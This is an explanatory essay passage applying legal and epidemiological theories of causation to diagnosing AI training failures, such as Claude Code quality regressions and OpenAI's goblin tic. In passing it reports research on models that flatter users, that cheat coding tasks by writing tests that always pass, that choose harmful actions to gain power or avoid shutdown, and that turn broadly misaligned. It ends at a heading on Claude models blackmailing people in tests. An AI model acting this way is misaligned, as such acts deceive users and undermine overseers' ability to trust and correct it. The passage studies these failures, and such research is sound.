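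Richard Fumerton and Ken Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, call Wright's analysis the most successful and influential work in its area in recent years, but they examine it critically. A central problem is preemption, in which one cause produces a result before another cause can produce the same result. In a stock example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's arrives first. Given both throws, the laws of physics and an intact bottle at the start, Billy's throw also seems to be a necessary element of a set that guarantees a broken bottle, but his rock didn't break it. If "sufficient" only means that the conditions guarantee the result, the test wrongly counts Billy's throw as a cause. If it means that the conditions *cause* the result, the definition of causation is circular.

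Wright replies in *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability* by grounding causation in the laws of nature and how particular situations instantiate them. On this view, a set of conditions counts only if the process the law describes was completed. Billy's rock never struck an intact bottle, so his process was incomplete. In *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, Wright (2021) reports that academics generally accept the test and that courts increasingly do once they hear of it, though he is not a neutral source.

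Preemption could easily happen in training because the stages come in order. Suppose supervised fine-tuning makes a model flatter users as much as it ever will, and a later reward signal would have made a candid model flatter them just as much. The reward signal then has no further effect on flattery. Something like this may have happened with the small models that Yang and colleagues studied, whose sycophancy scores had almost reached their final level before preference training began.

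The epidemiological version goes back to Kenneth Rothman, who in 1976, as *Educational note* recounts, described disease as the result of sets of component causes that are sufficient when they act together. Rothman and Greenland define a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions and events that inevitably produces the disease. Epidemiologists often draw each sufficient cause as a pie whose slices are its components. The 0.4 case has one pie with three slices, while the 0.6 case has three pies with two slices each (A with B, A with C, and B with C). Blocking one component leaves every pie that contains it incomplete, but in the 0.6 case one pie always remains complete.

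A common complaint about the sufficient-cause model is that its mechanisms can't be observed. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* points out that several mechanisms are often compatible with the same effect in one individual, and concludes that the model matters for concepts rather than for drawing inferences from data. A developer who knows only that the flattery stopped when A was removed can't tell whether the three pushes were 0.4 each, or 1.1, 0.1 and 0.1, or 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Defenders answer that the model was made for a different question. *Unraveling Causality* matches counterfactual comparison to "what if?" and the sufficient-cause model to "why does it happen?". A developer who can afford it can also train all eight versions, one for each combination of the three causes, whereas an epidemiologist can't observe the same patient under eight different sets of conditions.

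Redundancy also makes causes harder to detect in data. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, show that if people acquire more than one sufficient cause during a study, the study underestimates the effect of each, and a true cause can appear to have no effect. They count a factor as a cause if the disease would not have occurred *when it did* without it, even if the person would have fallen ill later anyway. Charlie Poole objected in a reply, *How many are affected?*, that redundancy in this sense depends on when the investigator chooses to end the study. In Gatto and Campbell's example, one hypothetical patient develops liver cancer after four years, but would have developed it after eight without a certain genetic deletion. The deletion therefore raises her risk in a six-year study but not in a twelve-year one.

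Poole is right that the answer depends on the stopping point, and the same is true in training. If the three pushes of 0.6 build up steadily over a training run instead of acting at once, the total passes 1.0 after 56 percent of the run with all three changes, and after 83 percent with one missing. Each change is therefore a needed cause of the flattery if the company stops at 70 percent, but none is if it finishes the run. The stopping point is less arbitrary in training than in a medical study, though, because the version that the company releases is the one that does the harm.

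### How much would have to be different?

Wright's test and the pies count all three changes as causes in both the 0.4 and 0.6 cases. Joseph Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) gives a definition that treats the two cases differently. It represents a situation with variables and equations that determine each variable's value from the others. For the update, each change is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and flattery is 1 if the total push exceeds 1.0.

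A factor, or a group of factors, is then a cause if three conditions hold. First, it and the effect both actually happened. Second, changing its value would have prevented the effect, possibly with some other variables frozen at their actual values. Third, no smaller part of the group meets the first two conditions. Freezing lets the definition handle Suzy and Billy. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we freeze that fact and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because whichever variables we freeze, whether the bottle breaks does not depend on it.

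Halpern illustrates redundancy with a forest fire involving lightning and an arsonist's match. If the forest burns only when both occur, each is a cause. If either is enough, neither alone passes Halpern's test for being a cause, because removing one leaves the other in place, whether or not the test holds it fixed, and the forest still burns. Only the two together are a cause, and Halpern calls each "part of a cause".

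In the 0.4 case, A, B and C are therefore three separate causes. In the 0.6 case, removing A and B lowers the total to 0.6 and stops the flattery, so that pair is a cause, as are the other two pairs. Each change here is only part of a cause. In this example, Halpern's causes are the same as the smallest repairs in the earlier table, so his definition is convenient for someone who has to fix the model.

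One drawback is that the verdict depends on which variables the investigator includes. In Halpern's own example, if the model of the forest fire has separate variables for a fire from lightning only, a fire from the match only and a fire from both, then lightning and the match each become full causes again. The same thing happens with the 0.6 update if the company records two grades of flattery, mild for a total push up to 1.5 and severe above it. The full update, at 1.8, produces severe flattery. If we hold mild flattery at its actual value, absent, and remove A, no flattery of either grade remains, so A is now a cause in its own right. Halpern regards this as a virtue because people who include the mechanism or the intensity in the model do so because they care about it. That reply is persuasive as long as investigators choose their variables before they know who will be blamed as a result.

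Halpern had earlier conceded a more general limitation in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008). He wrote that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations", and he repaired the Halpern-Pearl definition by adding a theory of what normally happens. In the example, the equation doesn't distinguish the weakness of the primary signal from the presence of A. An investigator who blames A rather than the signal relies on a view of what was normal, namely that the signal had been at 1.0 for years and A was new.

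Another extension replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Hana Chockler and Halpern define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

$$\frac{1}{N+1},$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so $N$ is 0 and each voter has a responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11–0, five other voters have to switch before one vote becomes decisive, and each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

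A, B and C each have a responsibility of 1 in the 0.4 case. In the 0.6 case each has 1/2, because the company would have to undo one other change before undoing that one made a difference. The denominator is the number of changes the company would have to undo, including the one in question. Unlike Shapley values, degrees of responsibility need not sum to 1, and here they sum to 3 and 1.5. The degrees also don't reflect the sizes of the pushes. Pushes of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 would still give 1/2 each, since any two would be enough.

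Chockler and Halpern don't claim that responsibility, as a number computed from counterfactuals, can settle who behaved badly. They deliberately left out intentions and alternative courses of action, and claim only that their definitions may help to clarify moral questions. To account for ignorance, they define a second measure, the degree of blame, which is the responsibility that an agent should have expected before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle holds live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. In the 0.4 case, suppose the team behind A had thought it equally likely that the update would contain both of the other changes or neither. Its responsibility would be 1 if both were there and 0 if neither was, so its degree of blame is 1/2. The team would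 have known which if it had asked what else was going into the update.

### Three failures that looked like one

All of these accounts assume there is one failure to explain. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software with its Claude models, complained for weeks that its answers had become worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published that April, traced the complaints to three separate changes. All three were to the product around the models, not to their training. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface, which had not changed, noticed no difference.

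| Change | In force | Models affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default "reasoning effort", which makes the model think less before it answers | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | The tool seemed less intelligent |
| Faulty deletion of the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetful, repetitive work and odd choices of tools |
| A system prompt line that limited the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

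Each change reached different users on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. At first Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the reports from ordinary variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems.

The three changes can't have jointly caused the whole episode, because they were never all in effect at once. The length limit took effect six days after Anthropic had fixed the deletion bug, so it can't have combined with either of the earlier changes. If someone's code got worse on April 17, keeping the reasoning effort unchanged wouldn't have prevented it. The lower effort and the bug could have affected the same person at once only between March 26 and April 7.

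Joint causes do appear within the separate failures. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour, to make resuming it cheaper. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn. The failure therefore required both a session that had gone idle and the absence of an unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. That change corresponds to Mackie's sprinkler. It also hid the bug from Anthropic's engineers when they tested the version customers were using, and they took more than a week to find and confirm what Anthropic calls "the root cause" of this one bug.

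According to Anthropic, the length limit did damage "in combination with other prompt changes". Engineers found it by deleting lines of the system prompt and running a broader set of evaluations than they had used before release. One of these evaluations showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Deleting one line at a time will find a line that was needed for the damage, as this one evidently was, but it would miss two lines that were each enough to do the same damage, because deleting either would leave the other in place.

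Separate failures, unlike joint ones, can sensibly be divided into shares. If Anthropic sorted the complaints by the change that caused each one, the shares would add up to at most 100 percent, apart from complaints in late March and early April that would not have arisen without both the lower effort and the bug. Each repair would also remove its own share of complaints, whether or not Anthropic had made the other repairs.

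## Did one reward signal make OpenAI's models talk about goblins?

Anthropic could trace each problem with Claude Code to a setting, a bug or a line of text, since none came from training. Developers seldom find such a definite cause for a training failure. But in *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026), OpenAI traced its models' talk about goblins largely to a single reward signal and wrote that it had found "the root cause".

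Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, a mostly comic failure. The case is a good test of whether such failures have a single cause, because counting a word is much easier than measuring flattery.

### The evidence against the "Nerdy" reward

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI didn't give the underlying rates, so it's unclear how common either word was before or after the increase. The company wasn't especially alarmed at the time, and it acknowledges that the habit may have started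 before GPT-5.1.

Goblin mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were getting them. One of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT was "Nerdy", whose system prompt described the model as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" that should enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

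This concentration doesn't show that training was responsible. A model with no special training might mention goblins more often if its system prompt asked for playfulness, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may be more likely to ask about fantasy games. OpenAI thought the prompt partly explained the quirkiness.

OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding tool, to compare responses that the model had written during reinforcement learning. Staff compared responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task without those words. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score the responses with those words higher. Since both responses answered the same task, users' taste in topics can't explain the difference.

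OpenAI didn't disclose the number of datasets, which affects how strong the evidence is. Sixteen out of 21 would give 76.2 percent, and so would 160 out of 210. A signal unrelated to goblins would favor them in at least 16 of 21 independent datasets about 1.3 percent of the time. If OpenAI had searched 30 such signals, the chance of at least one doing so would be about one in three. With 210 datasets, chance is ruled out. Even with 21, it would be quite a coincidence if the signal that stood out belonged to the personality where goblin mentions were concentrated, so the link is convincing.

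It is less clear why the signal gave these responses high scores. Perhaps it favored creature metaphors in particular, or perhaps it favored playfulness and responses that mentioned goblins tended to be more playful in other ways. The effect on training would be similar, because reinforcement learning makes the whole response more likely, including the mention of goblins.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions came from responses without it. To find out why, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions tripled from 30 to 90 per thousand responses with the prompt, they would have roughly tripled without it too, from about 0.4 to 1.2. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy personality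 to the model's general behavior.

Another possible explanation is a signal that applied to every response and favored vivid metaphors by the same margin everywhere. In the idealized formula for reinforcement learning that Shapira and colleagues used for sycophancy, a reward multiplies the odds of a behavior, so such a signal would also raise both rates by about the same proportion. The audit makes this less likely, since the Nerdy signal stood out, but OpenAI gave no figures for the other signals. Retraining the model without the Nerdy reward would have shown how much of the rise depended on it, but OpenAI reported no such run. Bogdanovici's *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* lists other missing information, including absolute rates, confidence intervals and how much the prompt, the reward, reused training data and users who imitate the model each contributed.

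Some evidence from outside OpenAI suggests the habit was in the models' parameters, not only in ChatGPT's prompts. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post published just before OpenAI's explanation, quotes Arena, a website where the public compares models, as confirming the pattern in its own traffic. The blogger then spent about an hour trying to provoke goblins and mostly failed. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, and none of its ten replies to a question about fantasy and adventure mentioned a goblin. The blogger took this as evidence against an artifact of training on human feedback. But a reward for a playful style would mainly teach the model to mention goblins when it is being playful, and a one-word quiz gives it little chance to be. One commenter, who had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humor and told it they liked the goblins,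 got them every other turn.

### How a tic can outlive its reward

OpenAI attributes the spread to a feedback loop. The Nerdy signal rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses happen to mention goblins, so training makes goblins more common in the model's writing. Developers reuse model-written responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and some of those examples contain goblins. A model trained on them mentions goblins more often, and some of its responses can become examples in turn. Even after the Nerdy signal is removed from the score, the examples stay in the dataset until someone takes them out.

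When OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The data evidently contained examples that could feed the loop, but OpenAI didn't say how many of them earlier models had written or how much they strengthened the habit.

An experiment partly inspired by OpenAI's post suggests that reusing outputs may have mattered a good deal. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on thousands of responses that all mentioned a goblin. They trained some models with no system prompt, some with a particular system prompt, and some in both ways, one after the other. The table shows how often the models then mentioned goblins, averaged over three choices of system prompt.

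| Goblin training | Mentions under the particular prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under the particular prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then under the particular prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

When the model was trained to mention goblins under only one system prompt, it mentioned them almost only under that prompt. The same was true when the prompt copied the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, where the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher than under other prompts. But when the model had first been trained to mention goblins with no system prompt, the same further training raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4 to 68.0 percent.

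Zhao and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model has a default persona that influences its behavior under every prompt, so changes to it spread widely, while changes only to a very different persona stay local. To test this, they took each base model before fine-tuning and measured how far each prompt moved its internal activity from its usual state. Across 120 fine-tuned models, behaviors trained under more distant prompts tended to spread less, with an average correlation of 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other.

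If OpenAI reused goblin-filled responses without the Nerdy prompt that elicited them, it would have taught the habit directly to the default persona, as in the first row of the table. OpenAI didn't say whether the reused examples kept their prompts. The comparison with the table is loose either way, because the researchers put a goblin in every example and trained by imitation rather than reward. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, they saw a rewarded behavior spread without any reuse of outputs. A model trained under an expert-programmer prompt learned to cheat on coding tasks by writing its own test that always passed. It cheated 49.8 percent of the time under that prompt and 53.6 percent of the time under one that forbade cheating.

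### What started the goblins and what kept them going

A starting cause first brings about a behavior or makes it common, and a sustaining cause keeps it going afterwards. The two can call for different repairs. Suppose that the Nerdy reward adds 4 goblin mentions per 10,000 responses to every model trained with it, and that each new model inherits $k$ times its predecessor's rate through reused outputs. The rate in each generation is then

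$$g_{t+1} = k\,g_t + s,$$

where $s$ is 4 with the reward and 0 without it. The company starts from a model that never mentions goblins, trains three generations with the reward and then removes it. The table gives the resulting mentions per 10,000 responses. All the numbers are invented.

| Generation | $k = 0$ | $k = 0.5$ | $k = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with the reward | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2, with the reward | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.8 |
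| 3, with the reward | 4.0 | 7.0 | 14.6 |
| 4, without it | 0 | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| 5, without it | 0 | 1.8 | 21.0 |
| 6, without it | 0 | 0.9 | 25.2 |

The reward is necessary in every column, since without it the models would never have started talking about goblins. If $k$ is 0.5, removing the reward is enough to make the habit fade. If $k$ is 1.2, removing it after the third generation is not enough, and the company also has to filter the reused outputs.

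GPT-5.5 looks at first like an example of the last column, because the habit seems to have been growing without the reward that started it. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking then "plummeted", according to a caption to OpenAI's chart in PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*. GPT-5.5 never launched with Nerdy, yet its rate of goblin mentions was higher than GPT-5.4's even without that personality.

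The timing doesn't support that conclusion. OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it had found the cause, so the Nerdy reward was presumably still part of the training even though ChatGPT no longer offered the personality. The reward and the reused data may both have contributed to the rise, so the rise isn't evidence that either could have sustained the habit alone. The earlier fall doesn't help, because it could have happened without any change in training. If two thirds of the mentions came from responses written under the Nerdy prompt, withdrawing the prompt would remove most of them without changing the model's parameters.

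### One incentive among many

OpenAI's short answer was that "model behavior is shaped by many small incentives" and that one of them came from the Nerdy training. Press coverage mostly left out the other incentives. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) attributed the Nerdy personality's creature language to "a single reward mechanism", and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* named the Nerdy training as the cause, though it also mentioned the feedback loop. OpenAI had encouraged the single-cause reading by writing of "the root cause" and by not identifying any of the other incentives.

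The reward was not a sufficient root cause by itself, because reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already writes at least occasionally. Commenters on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* suggested that the goblins first came from old hacker slang, and one quoted a Unix manual in which a gnome inside the system collects the characters that the user types. The Nerdy prompt's request for playful language probably also helped. If OpenAI's models resemble the small ones that Zhao and colleagues trained, the habit may have needed further training to spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

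The reward is a better candidate for the origin of the increase, although some doubt remains because OpenAI said the habit may predate GPT-5.1. OpenAI didn't explain why the signal favored creatures. Before the company published its findings, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of human raters had been very fond of goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their influence. He was right that a reward was involved, but OpenAI didn't say whether people or a model had produced the Nerdy scores. If a few raters produced them, someone looking for the first cause could reasonably blame those raters or whoever chose them.

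The claim that one reward signal was the root cause fits best if a root cause means whatever has to be corrected to stop a failure from recurring. But OpenAI removed the signal from training and also filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. The filtering would have been unnecessary if the company had been confident that the habit would fade without the reward.

Both repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the user's question. Willison (2026) quoted the instruction the day before OpenAI published its explanation. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the parameters, and OpenAI published a command that deletes the instruction for anyone who wants the habit back.

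OpenAI does not appear to have reported since then whether the habit has disappeared from models trained after the repairs. Bogdanovici expects a model without goblins to develop another stylistic marker. If that happens, the repair might still satisfy Google's definition of a root cause, which concerns the same failure happening again in the same way, but it would not meet the NRC's requirement that the correction also prevent similar conditions. Even if a later model didn't mention creatures unusually often, that wouldn't show whether removing the reward had been enough, because OpenAI also filtered the data.

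## How can a developer find out which causes mattered?

The most direct way to learn what a training change contributed is ablation, in which the developer trains the model again without that change and compares the results. For the goblins, OpenAI could have trained four models, one for each combination of the Nerdy reward and the reused examples. Comparing them would have shown whether either cause was enough alone or the habit needed both. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of possible causes, so developers usually test only some of them, and their choice limits what they can learn.

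### Adding changes, removing them, or trying every combination

Suppose a company puts three changes, A, B and C, into one update, and the new model flatters its users. The company could add each change to the old recipe separately, which takes four runs including the old model. This misses changes that cause the flattery only in combination, as the earlier table of eight versions showed. OpenAI tests adjustments independently before combining them, so its first chance to notice a joint effect is when it evaluates the combined model.

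The company could instead remove one change at a time from the failed update, which also takes four runs but misses redundant causes. If the flattery remains after each removal, an engineer can't tell whether any two of the changes are enough to cause it, whether each is enough alone, or whether the cause is a fourth change that nobody listed.

Removing a possible cause can also give different answers depending on the test. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) describes a five-component reward for teaching a small model to use software tools. The researchers retrained the model with each component set to zero in turn. Without the component that scored the details of each tool call, the model did 4.2 points worse on one benchmark and better on another, because it went back to calling tools aggressively.

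A company that does both sets of runs for three changes will have trained all eight combinations. When the number of changes $k$ is larger, the two sets fall far short of the full $2^k$ combinations.

| Design | Runs for 3 changes | For 5 | For 10 | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one at a time | 4 | 6 | 11 | Changes that matter only together |
| Remove one at a time | 4 | 6 | 11 | Changes that can replace one another |
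| Add one and remove one | 8 | 12 | 22 | With 5 or more changes, which groups in between are enough |
| Half of the combinations | 4 | 16 | 512 | Differences between some single and joint effects |
| All combinations | 8 | 32 | 1,024 | Nothing among the listed changes, apart from chance |

The full set uses its runs more efficiently than the table suggests. Two models trained by the same recipe differ slightly because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. If this variation has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between one model with A and one without it has an error of about $1.4\sigma$. In the full set of eight, four models include A and four don't, and the difference between the two averages has an error of about $0.7\sigma$. A company adding changes one at a time would have to train each of its four models four times, 16 runs in all, to measure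 A's effect as precisely.

Statisticians also use fractional designs, which test only a chosen subset of the combinations. For three changes, one design with half the combinations consists of A alone, B alone, C alone and all three together. The estimated effect of A is the average of the two runs with A minus the average of the two without it. But B and C are either both present or both absent in the runs with A, and exactly one of them is present in each run without A. A developer therefore can't tell an effect of A from a joint effect of B and C using these runs alone. This design also gives the same result whether each push is 0.4 or 0.6, since in both cases the only model tested that flatters is the one with all three changes.

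Fractional designs work well when joint effects are small, but that is in doubt after a failure like GPT-4o's. They are safer with more changes. With five changes and a well-chosen 16 of the 32 possible runs, the effect of each single change is mixed only with a joint effect of the other four, and the effect of each pair only with a joint effect of the remaining three.

### What the runs cost

How many experiments a company can run depends mainly on which stage of training it has to repeat. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models, small by commercial standards, from scratch. Each run took about 20,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At that rate, training all eight combinations of three changes would take 160,000 chip-hours, and training each combination three times to allow for chance would take 480,000. The researchers trained each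 of their own versions only once because they couldn't afford repeats.

Repeating only post-training is usually much cheaper, but even that can exceed a budget. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, describes a plan to remove the components of a reward one at a time. One run ran out of memory at step 618, the developers paused another because of its cost, and a third was still waiting to run. Among the runs that finished, a model trained only on a score for correct answers collapsed, while one trained on several rewards under the same conditions did not. The other rewards evidently mattered as a group, but the runs that could have shown which of them mattered did not finish.

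Chance is a bigger problem for joint effects than for single ones. The joint effect of two changes, or their interaction, is

$$y_{AB} - y_A - y_B + y_0,$$

where each $y$ is the rate of the bad behavior with the changes named in the subscript, and $y_0$ is the rate with neither. Suppose that the rates are 5 percent with neither change, 10 with A, 12 with B and 40 with both. The interaction is then 23 points. All four runs add their errors to it. If the rate varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points, one model per recipe leaves an error of 6 points. Cutting that to 2 takes nine models per recipe, or 36 in total. An interaction of 23 points would show up without all that repetition, while one of 5 points would not.

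One common way to save money when testing causes is to train several versions from the same partly trained model, so that they differ only in what comes afterwards. Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems throughout pretraining in one version and only in the last 1 percent of it in another. After post-training, the first version chose a harmful action in 13.2 percent of test questions and the second in 15.2 percent, so the cheaper version would have been nearly as informative in this case.

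The other way is to experiment on a small model and assume that a large one would react similarly. *Mirage or Method* (2025) reports that the effect of a noisy reward signal depends on how well the model already suits the task, so a bad signal that ruins a small model may do little harm to a strong one. The developer would then blame the wrong cause.

Ablation also treats each signal as present or absent, whereas developers mostly adjust weights. A sweep trains one model at each of several weights. With the pupils' signal at a weight of 1, the tutoring chatbot from the first section starts to prefer praise when the checker's weight falls below 0.6. A company that had tried only 1 and 0.5 would know that the change mattered, but not how close those settings were to the threshold. Sweeping two weights at six settings each takes 36 runs.

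*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) reports a smaller sweep, with six settings and two training recipes. The reward combined two signals, one for the final answer and one for the steps leading to it, with weights that always added up to 1. When only the final answer counted, the models became worse than the pretrained model at one family of reasoning tasks. A weight of 0.2 on the steps was enough to prevent this. But because raising one weight lowered the other, the sweep can't separate the effect of rewarding the steps from the effect of rewarding the final answer less. OpenAI's account of the thumbs signal has the same ambiguity.

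### Experiments that vary two causes at once

Studies that vary several rewards mostly measure skill, though a few recent experiments have measured conduct. For example, *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) compares two rewards separately and together, and the combination gives the most accurate answers.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, tried to make a model less sycophantic without telling it the correct answers. The model writes a group of responses to the same true-or-false question, which includes the user's own opinion. Each response gives an answer and a guess at how many of the others will answer "true". The reward for a response is

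$$\log\frac{\text{share of the group that gave its answer}}{\text{share that the group predicted}} + \text{prediction score}.$$

The first term, the information score, rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 60 percent of responses answer "true" and every response predicted 50 percent, the "true" responses score about 0.18 and the others about −0.22. The prediction score is highest when the predicted share matches the actual share. With both terms, the model changed its answer under pressure from the user 4 percent of the time, down from 23 percent.

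Mytsyk and colleagues then varied the weights of the terms. Without the prediction score, sycophancy did not fall. With the prediction score alone, it fell, but by less than with both terms. The information score therefore helped only when combined with the prediction score, and a developer who tested each term alone would have discarded it. It probably failed alone because a response can raise its information score by predicting that few others will agree with it, and only the prediction score penalizes that.

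This reward needed the prediction score to reduce sycophancy, but another reward the researchers tried, which does not use predictions, reduced it too. They suspect the effect comes from a feature both share, a larger reward for rarer answers, though they call this a conjecture because they compared only four mechanisms on one dataset. In Mackie's terms, the prediction score was a necessary part of one of several sufficient sets. An ablation can show only that a part is necessary within the recipe the developer ablated.

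Tice and colleagues trained four models whose pretraining data differed only in its content about AI, then gave all four the same post-training. Before and after post-training, they asked the models to choose between two actions in thousands of invented situations. One action was harmful but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before post-training, on the questions that the synthetic documents covered.

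| Pretraining data | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| The same, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% documents on badly behaved AI | 51% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% documents on well-behaved AI | 9% |

After post-training, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI made fewer harmful choices than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in later training. If so, the same documents make the behavior more common at one stage and less common at a later one, so whether they caused it depends on the rest of the training.

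The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the evidence that good examples help. The initial rise from 45 to 51 percent comes from comparing one model of each kind, and it did not appear on a second set of questions that the documents had not covered, where both models scored 40 percent. Random guessing would score 50 percent, so the rise may be little more than a shift toward chance. The fall to 9 percent is too large to dismiss this way, and it also appeared on the second set.

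In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples begins to misbehave in unrelated areas. They fine-tuned models on different mixtures of computer code with security flaws and ordinary helpful conversation, training three models at most mixtures and six at some. When a system prompt asked GPT-4o to format its answers like code, 22.3 percent of the answers were misaligned at a mixture with 20 percent insecure code and 25.0 percent at a mixture with 90 percent, so most of the effect was already present at 20 percent.

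On some individual questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate mixture and then fell as the share of insecure code rose further. The repeated runs make chance an unlikely explanation. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of data interact in a way "more complex than simple dilution". Pushes that simply add up, like those in the invented update, would not produce such a peak, so a developer shouldn't expect the problem to shrink in proportion to cuts in a suspect dataset.

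A fourth experiment concerns models trained on the outputs of other models, as in the goblin feedback loop. A student model can inherit its teacher's misalignment even from outputs that look harmless. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin and Nayak, 2026) found that, with the same teacher, the choice of data changed how much misalignment the student inherited, while the teacher determined the subjects and tasks where it was strongest. Which of the two is the main cause therefore depends on whether the developer is asking how much the student misbehaves or in which subjects and tasks.

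None of these four experiments tested whether combining a reward based on users' approval with a second training change produces flattery. They make OpenAI's April 2025 explanation plausible, but it has not been tested directly.

### Searching the data for suspects

Retraining is expensive, so researchers also look for ways to trace a behavior back to particular training data. To do this, Yang and colleagues followed sycophancy through the training of three small open models and measured activity inside them.

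They took 450 questions in which a person states an opinion and asks the model to choose between two answers. For each question, they recorded the model's internal activity when it gave the answer that agreed with the person and when it gave the other answer. The average difference between the two is a direction in the model's activity that may represent sycophancy. To check, they added this direction to each model's activity while it answered 20 new prompts. A judge's rating of sycophancy, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 23.0 to 49.5 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3, but barely changed for OLMo 3. They then ran samples of the training data through each model and measured how far the resulting activity pointed in the same direction.

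Supervised fine-tuning data and preference data had similar scores on average, but supervised fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples. In all three families, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. Many of them described characters and contained words such as "pleased" and "glad".

A ranking like this narrows thousands of possible causes to a short list without any retraining. It can't prove that any of them caused the failure, and Yang and colleagues write that their scores are not causally definitive. A dataset may score highly because of its cheerful tone without teaching deference. A dataset's size is also a poor measure of its effect. In the preference data of all three families, the preferred responses pointed further toward sycophancy than the rejected ones, so a small preference dataset could increase sycophancy more than a large supervised one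 that merely contains the same tone.

The method also can't examine a training stage without example responses. For reinforcement learning, OLMo 3's developers released only prompts and rewards, so there were no responses to score. Yet the largest single rise in the model's tendency to side with users' opinions came in a reinforcement learning stage, after preference training.

Influence functions estimate how a model's behavior would change if one training example had counted slightly more or less. Like removing examples one at a time, this can miss causes that many examples share. If ten thousand examples all teach the model to flatter, each may get a score near zero because none matters much individually. Developers can add up the scores for a whole dataset, but doing so assumes that the examples act independently. Data attribution is best used to decide which ablations are worth running.

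### Why did Claude models blackmail people in tests?

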